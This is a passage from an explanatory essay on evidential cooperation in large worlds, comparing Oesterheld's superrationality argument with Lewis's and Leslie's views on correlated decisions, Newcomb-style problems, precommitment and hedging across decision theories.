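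For simplicity, Buhler treats decisions as either linked or not. Oesterheld's arithmetic works even with very weak correlations, so the rarity of close links would not refute it. The claim that agents are more often linked to others with the same values is more damaging. DiGiovanni (2025) also defends that claim in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, using a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. In his view, the model applies to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences.

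Another worry is that some agents might correlate *negatively* with us, becoming less likely to cooperate if we do. Oesterheld thinks such agents are rare. If you learned that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would raise your estimate of how many others cooperate, and he sees no reason for evolution to produce many minds that invert the usual reasoning. He also argues mathematically that three agents cannot all be perfectly negatively correlated with one another, because if A does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A does the same as C. More generally, if cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, covariance measures how much two agents' choices vary together. If there are a million other agents, an average agent's covariances with them can add up to as much as 250,000 but no less than −0.25.

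That limit applies to the total across all the other agents. You could correlate positively with the million agents who share your values and negatively with the million who do not, and still be within the limit. Both correlations would then make cooperating worse for your values, so this argument does not answer the worry about near-copies.

### What the cooperators should aim for

Agents who decide to cooperate still have to settle what to do for one another. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions, which are numerical measures of how much each agent values each outcome. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that a compromise goal must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions if it rates one option at least as highly as another whenever every agent does.

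He also argues that agents should not give their own values extra weight. Suppose two agents in similar positions can each produce either 10 units for themselves or 11 for the other. If both favour their own values even moderately, each gets 10 units instead of 11.

Oesterheld had no general proof that biased weights waste possible gains. Treutlein (2023) proved a closely related result in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He assumed that what happens in each universe adds separately to each agent's total, and that agents can smoothly trade off one set of values against another. Under these assumptions, if two agents maximize different weighted sums, some other combination of acts would benefit at least one agent and harm none.

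Treutlein disagrees with Oesterheld about how to weight utility functions when adding them up. The functions have no common unit, so someone must first decide how to scale them. Oesterheld favours scaling them so that each has the same variance, or spread, across the possible outcomes. Treutlein gives a two-player example in which this method picks an outcome that leaves one player 3 units better off and the other 1 unit worse off than without cooperation. A rational player who foresaw this loss would not take part.

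Treutlein prefers the *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard result in bargaining theory, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility rises steadily with the total they spend on her goals, but each player's spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns. If they each spend everything on their own goals, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's. Her utility rises to about 11.3 and his to about 3.85, although together they spend less on his goals than he would have spent alone.

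Unlike Alice and Bob, agents in a multiverse do not know who else is there. In Treutlein's fuller model, your expected gain depends on how likely you think it is that other agents have different values and will cooperate. If you are certain that all of them share your values, there is nothing to trade. In one version of the model, as the probability you assign to agents with the other values falls, the gains from trade fall roughly in proportion to its square, or more slowly if returns diminish faster.

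Treutlein also finds that the Nash solution can be unstable, because some agents may do better by forming a smaller group without the rest. He shows that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, in the sense that each agent's act has the highest expected value given that she does it. But any other outcome that is at least as good for everyone as each pursuing her own goals can also be an equilibrium. The model therefore shows that evidential cooperation is coherent, but not that agents should expect it. He also leaves open how to tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other, and he assumes a finite number of agents, although he thinks an infinite universe is the most likely setting for ECL.

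### Whom to help

In ordinary cooperation, you help people who can help you back. Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperation doesn't require this, and illustrates it with a long line of players. Each can give $5 to the next player or keep $2 for herself, and nobody knows her own position. Nobody can repay the player who helped her, even if the game is repeated. But your giving is evidence that the player before you, who faces the same choice, also gives. In the same way, you have reason to help distant agents who can do nothing for you, because your helping them may be evidence that others, whom you cannot help, will help you.

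This case also depends on the players not knowing their positions. If they knew them, the first would keep her $2, since nobody comes before her. The second could work this out and would keep hers, and so on for each later player.

Oesterheld's one exception to his rule is that you can leave out agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all, because other superrational agents who make the same exception will still include you. But you do not have to check what any particular agent has done. A comment on Nguyen and Aldred's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), an FAQ about objections to ECL, contrasts this with acausal trade, in which agents make deals by modelling each other and usually want to verify that the other side is cooperating.

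Oesterheld lists several conditions that an agent's values must meet before anyone can trade with her in this way:

- She must care about outcomes, and not only about her own mental states or about following rules herself.
- She must care about what happens in places where other cooperators live. He imagines a species that cares only about its own members, who could not exist under our laws of physics. We could do nothing for them.
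- Others must be able to work out roughly what she values. He thinks that human psychology and the study of evolution give us at least weak evidence about this.
- Others must have the power to help her, and both sides must be able to gain. A queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, with 100 tons of steel each, have nothing to trade, because any steel that one uses for the other is an equal loss to herself or himself.

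The last case would change if one ruler's steel were better suited to the other's product. Oesterheld says that agents who each want many things could gain from a division of labour. Stein-Perlman's *Universes can specialize* (2026) develops this idea, proposing that each universe produce whatever it has the greatest comparative advantage in.

### Practical advice

Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation between people with different values, encouraging moral reflection and a plurality of moral views, and spreading the idea of superrational cooperation. He advises against campaigning for your own values at the expense of other cooperators', because doing so would be evidence that people elsewhere with opposing values are doing the same. He thinks the most important step may be to ensure that future AI systems reason correctly about decision theory. Such a system could work out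 the right compromise for itself, correct our mistakes about it, and stop compromising if it found no other agents. Its developers would still have to give it good values, because these would affect the compromise.

Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) began a series of posts on what ECL would mean in practice. Later posts consider whether our choices are analogous to those of distant AI systems, and whether we could benefit those systems' values. CLR, which hosts Oesterheld's paper, lists this later work but says ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

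## Where the two views part and what a causal decision theorist could accept

Lewis and Oesterheld agree about the payoffs in a dilemma between replicas and agree that neither player influences the other. They disagree about whether a correlation without influence is a reason to act.

### Leslie's symmetric universe

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) argued that it is. He imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror, but when he pushes against it, he feels flesh instead of glass. The universe is symmetric and deterministic, and the figure in front of him is a double who does in the other half whatever he does in his own, so if he kills a bird with a stone, his double kills another.

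Leslie grants that he does not cause the second death, since his double throws the second stone. But he thinks he *ensures* it, so anyone who wants a bird dead in the other half need only kill one in this half. He calls this relation *quasi-causation* and holds that it is as good as causation for getting things done. The double also quasi-causes what Leslie does. Leslie considers the relation more than evidential because, in this universe, if he were to throw, his double would too.

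Leslie then argues against Lewis using replicas of the kind Lewis himself had described. Newcomb's predictor might run a computer model of you at high speed, so that the model chooses before you do. If you took the thousand, you would quasi-cause the model to have taken its simulated thousand, and the predictor, having watched the model, would have left the opaque box empty. Leslie therefore rejects Lewis's claim that a two-boxer "would get his million or not regardless of whether he took his thousand".

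Leslie also argues against relying on dominance. Suppose an actor tries to imitate your movements and occasionally fails. If you both confess, you each get a thousand minutes of freedom, and if neither of you does, you each get a million. Confessing earns you an extra thousand minutes whatever the actor does, but confessing for that reason would be foolish, because the actor will almost certainly copy you. Leslie thinks it is just as foolish with a replica that matches you equally well.

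A reply on Lewis's behalf can start from his account of counterfactuals. As IAI's *Infinite possibilities, infinite worlds* summarizes it, "if A, then C" is true if C holds in the most similar possible worlds where A is true. To find out what would have happened if you had thrown the stone, we keep the past as it was until just before the throw and then change as little as we can. Lewis allowed a small, local breach of the actual laws at this point. One such breach, in your brain, is enough to make you throw, but your replica would throw only if there were a second breach in his. So in the most similar world you throw and he does not. The actor would throw without a second breach, because he sees you move and follows. On this reconstruction, dominance holds with the replica because you don't influence him, but fails with the actor because you do.

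Leslie could answer that the lopsided world will never come about, and that a sensible person plans for outcomes that might. A causal decision theorist agrees that it won't, but she wants to know what difference her act would make. No experiment can settle this. Oesterheld cites Yudkowsky's observation that the rival theories predict the same result for the act you perform and differ only about the acts you don't. If you cooperate with a copy and both of you profit, the causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated even if you hadn't. Lewis reached the same standoff with one-boxers over the fact that they end up richer.

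Someone who accepts quasi-causation need not accept ECL. In Leslie's voting example, a Democrat who gets out of bed to vote may quasi-cause hundreds of similar people to do the same, including some Republicans. Leslie expects the Democrats to gain on balance, because a voter resembles members of her own party more than she resembles her opponents. The same asymmetry counts against cooperating with distant agents, as the worry about near-copies showed.

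### Chewing gum and the gene

Causal decision theorists have long answered such arguments with medical examples in which following a correlation looks foolish. Oesterheld discusses one from Yudkowsky, in which a study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than those who don't. Researchers discover a gene, CGTA, that makes people both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew gum. Chewing gum itself gives some protection against abscesses.

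| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Do not chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers your risk of dying by 10 percentage points if you have the gene and by 3 if you lack it. Suppose you think you have a 95% chance of having the gene if you chew and a 5% chance if you don't. Your probability of dying is then about 85% given that you chew and 15% given that you don't. You should therefore refuse the gum according to a simple evidential calculation, even though chewing would help you in either case.

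Oesterheld answers that the correlation in the gum case differs in kind from the one between similar decision-makers. A gene influences the choice to chew, whereas two agents who use the same decision procedure are linked by logic, because if the procedure leads to cooperation in one place, it leads to cooperation in the other. Under some decision theories, only the logical kind matters to the choice. Someone who follows Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, or Wolfgang Spohn's variant of causal decision theory, chews the gum and still cooperates with a replica.

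A strict evidential decision theorist can't give this answer, because they use conditional probabilities regardless of where the correlation comes from. The answer may also leave too few partners for ECL, since logic guarantees the same result only when the same procedure is applied to the same problem. A comment on *a sketch of acausal trade in practice* reports an argument by Sylvester Kollin that real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and are very unlikely to use identical approximations unless they are exact copies. Exact copies already share your values, while Oesterheld's billion weakly correlated agents would have to resemble you in some looser way. It is less clear that a correlation based on loose resemblance is a matter of logic.

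He also argues that an evidential decision theorist may chew the gum, much as defenders of the theory reply to Nozick's example of the scholar. The people in the study presumably didn't know that gum helps, so the gene probably worked by making them want gum. If you instead choose by applying a decision theory to the table, your choice is little evidence about your genes.

Whether being persuaded to chew is bad news depends on how the gene works. It would be bad news if the gene made its carriers easier to persuade with arguments for chewing. The same reasoning limits cooperation. Oesterheld accepts that if you cooperate for superrational reasons, you learn nothing about people who reject such reasons. Your choice is evidence only about agents whom similar arguments might persuade.

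Leslie instead holds that quasi-causation links one piece of behaviour to another, but not to the underlying factors that produce behaviour. If similar genes incline you and your identical twin to smoke, your smoking can quasi-cause your twin to smoke, but not to have the genes or the disease that comes with them.

Leslie's distinction gives the right answer in the gum case, and it allows cooperation with distant agents because that concerns what other agents do. But in Newcomb's problem, the distinction makes the answer depend on the predictor's method. If the predictor runs a model of you, the model's behaviour determines what is in the box. If she tests you for a gene that goes with one-boxing, the contents depend on the gene, and Leslie's reason for leaving the thousand disappears. A causal decision theorist can also ask why the distinction should matter, since she has no more influence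 over her twin's smoking than over her twin's genes.

### Binding yourself in advance

Some cooperation with copies makes sense even to a causal decision theorist. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a perfectly trustworthy predictor called Omega tells you that you will play the 20-player donation game tomorrow, with payoffs a thousand times higher. Tonight Omega will make 19 atom-for-atom copies of you to be the other players. Omega also leaves you a book that teaches you to commit yourself to any action by self-hypnosis.

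You care only about your own money. If you do nothing tonight, you and your copies will each reason tomorrow that you cannot influence the others, so you will all defect and get $5,000 each. If you hypnotize yourself tonight, the copies will inherit the commitment, and you will each get $38,000. Hypnotizing yourself tonight causally influences all 20 choices, so a causal decision theorist would do so.

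Oesterheld takes this as a sign that causal decision theory is flawed by its own standards. A defender of Lewis can reply that binding yourself tonight causes 19 other people to cooperate, while cooperating tomorrow causes no one else to. It can be rational to make yourself do something that would otherwise be irrational, if you profit from being the kind of person who does it.

Evidential decision theorists sometimes want to bind themselves too. In a problem called *counterfactual mugging*, Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you $100. Oesterheld thinks an agent should act as she would have committed herself to act before learning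 what she now knows. This feature of some decision theories is called *updatelessness*. A causal decision theorist would commit to paying only if Omega will base its prediction on her as she is after committing. On Oesterheld's view, she should commit even if Omega based its prediction on her past self, as long as she does not yet know how the coin landed.

For the same reason, she would not bind herself to cooperate with distant civilizations. Their inhabitants won't be copies of her made after she commits, so the commitment would change only her own behaviour. She would give up something she values without causing anyone to help her in return.

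Oesterheld sees one exception. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, near-copies of you are constantly coming into existence in new branches of reality, and a commitment you make now will influence all your successors in later branches. He concludes that a weaker version of his argument also applies to causal decision theorists.

How much weaker depends on what those successors want. They have no need to trade if they all keep your present values, but if their values drift apart over 30 years, they could gain from an agreement you make for them now. Because the branches cannot send each other anything, the agreement helps only successors who care about what happens in other branches, and not, for example, one who cares only about her own bank balance.

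### Other worlds and distant places

Lewis believed in infinitely many remote realities, which might make him seem an unlikely critic of reasoning about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he held that the best theory of possibility posits concrete possible worlds, and that a proposition is possible if and only if it is true at one of them. On this view, called *modal realism*, each world is an entire cosmos with no causal or spatiotemporal connection to any other (Bricker 2014).

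Robert Adams asked what would then be wrong with doing evil, since the same evil will occur in some other world if it does not occur in this one. Lewis replied in "A Road to Indifference?", a section of *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). Cresswell's *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005) quotes and discusses the main points.

Lewis's first reason is that when you want to live, you want to have a certain property yourself, not that somebody like you should live in some world or other. Cresswell compares this to a lottery. A person who buys a ticket knows that somebody will win, but she wants to be the winner.

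Lewis also thinks it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different. Every possibility necessarily occurs in some world, so the system contains the same goods and evils whatever you do. In a longer extract quoted in a forum post (sordavie 2004, *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism*), Lewis adds that many people just like you will decide one way and many the other, "but it still matters to you", and that the evils in other worlds "aren't your evils".

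Cresswell finds the appeal to what is yours a strange account of morality, and is not sure that Lewis meant it as one. His own answer is that, for a modal realist, saying that your counterpart in another world saves a drowning child means only that you could have saved her. That is no excuse for letting her drown. If you had no such counterpart, you could not have saved her and nobody could blame you.

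He contrasts this with a case from Mark Heller, in which Roz on Earth and Lisa on a distant planet can each save a different drowning child. Paired electrons in their brains guarantee that exactly one of them will choose to act, so if Roz saves her child, Lisa's drowns. Heller thinks Roz may have no clear duty to act, and that modal realism puts everyone in her position. Cresswell replies that Roz and Lisa live in the same world, so both children are part of actuality, whereas a counterpart's deeds in another world are not.

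Oesterheld's distant agents are like Lisa in this respect. An infinite space is one world in Lewis's sense, because all its parts are at some distance from one another. The amount of suffering in it could have been greater or smaller, so wanting less is not futile in Lewis's sense. His point about egocentric wants did not rule out caring about strangers in the actual world either. Lewis could accept that distant places matter and still deny that your choice improves them. Oesterheld does not rest his case on modal realism. He notes that if everything possible happens whatever we do, no act seems better than any other.

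An infinite space does raise a similar difficulty. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, consider a universe in which every physically possible arrangement of matter occurs infinitely often. If infinitely many agents save ten lives each, the total is infinite, but no larger than if each had saved one. To rank such outcomes, the paper compares them over larger and larger regions around you and counts one as better if it is ahead in every region beyond a certain size. But under this rule, moving people to different places can change the ranking even if everyone's welfare stays the same.

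### Hedging between the theories

A causal decision theorist might also cooperate because she could be wrong about decision theory. Philosophers are divided over Newcomb's problem. In a survey that Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one, so about 40% of those who picked a side were one-boxers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, that share was about 44%.

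MacAskill, Oesterheld, Treutlein and their co-authors argue that an altruist should not be certain of causal decision theory when experts disagree this much. If the stakes are very high according to one theory and very low according to the other, she should hedge by giving weight to both. In a large universe, her choice is evidence about very many other choices, which multiplies the stakes under evidential decision theory but leaves them unchanged under causal decision theory. In *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (2018), Treutlein had already offered three arguments of this general kind for letting ECL guide our actions.

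The two-value illustration from the case for ECL shows how strong the effect can be. By the causal rule, cooperating costs your values 1 unit. By the evidential rule, it brings them a net gain of 19,999. If you give the evidential rule a credence of only 1%, the expected gain from cooperating is

0.01 × 19,999 − 0.99 × 1 = 199.

Any credence above 1 in 20,000 would be enough, but this result depends on the assumed correlations. If agents who share your values respond five times as strongly as the others, the evidential rule gives a net loss of 20,001 for cooperating. Both theories then favour defecting, so hedging between them gives no reason to cooperate.

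The paper's example is a Newcomb problem with doses of a life-saving cure. The transparent box holds one dose, and the opaque box holds ten if a 99% reliable predictor expects you to take only that box. Taking only the opaque box is better by 8.8 lives on the evidential rule, and taking both is better by 1 life on the causal rule. If you have 1% credence in the evidential rule and 99% in the causal rule, taking both is still better, because 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1. But if about 1,025 other agents face the same problem, and each is one percentage point more likely to take one box if you do, taking one box becomes better.

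To support hedging, the authors change the prizes so that the transparent box holds a stick of gum and the opaque box may hold a million doses. Even someone who leans towards causal decision theory may then hesitate to take the gum. In an experiment by some of the authors and others, people were more likely to take only the opaque box when the evidential stakes were higher.

Hedging requires a common scale for the two theories. "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that this is easier here than with rival moral theories, because evidential and causal decision theorists can value every outcome identically and differ only over which probabilities to use. A critic may object that this scale favours the evidential side, since the evidential stakes grow with the number of correlated agents and the causal stakes do not. The paper replies with an example in which correlation shrinks the evidential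 stakes. One box holds $10,000 for charity, and another may hold $20,000. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, makes the same decision and gives to a cause that exactly undoes your charity's work. The causal stakes remain $10,000, but the twin reduces the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800. The scale therefore does not favour the evidential side by definition. But the paper treats such cases as rare, so in practice the evidential stakes would nearly always be larger, as the critic complained.

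Very small credences are a more serious worry. In an infinite universe, the evidential stakes grow without limit as you consider larger regions, so on the authors' preferred rule, *any* credence above zero in evidential decision theory is enough to outweigh the causal considerations. Oesterheld's reply to the charge that ECL is itself a gamble does not help here, because it relied on the agents deciding mostly independently. Evidential decision theory is either right for all of these agents or wrong for all of them, so adding more agents does not spread the risk.

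The authors also admit that they have not shown that anyone ought to hedge. If you are unsure which decision theory is right, you may also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, and so on without end. A causal decision theorist could avoid this regress by simply following the theory she finds most probable. But the authors point out that she would then turn down a convincing proof of the correct decision theory, even with ten lives possibly at stake. Suppose that, before she chooses between the boxes of medicine, someone offers to sell her a book from the distant future that contains such a proof for $5. By the causal rule, buying the book and then taking both boxes is worse than taking both boxes straight away, and buying it and being persuaded to take only one is worse still.
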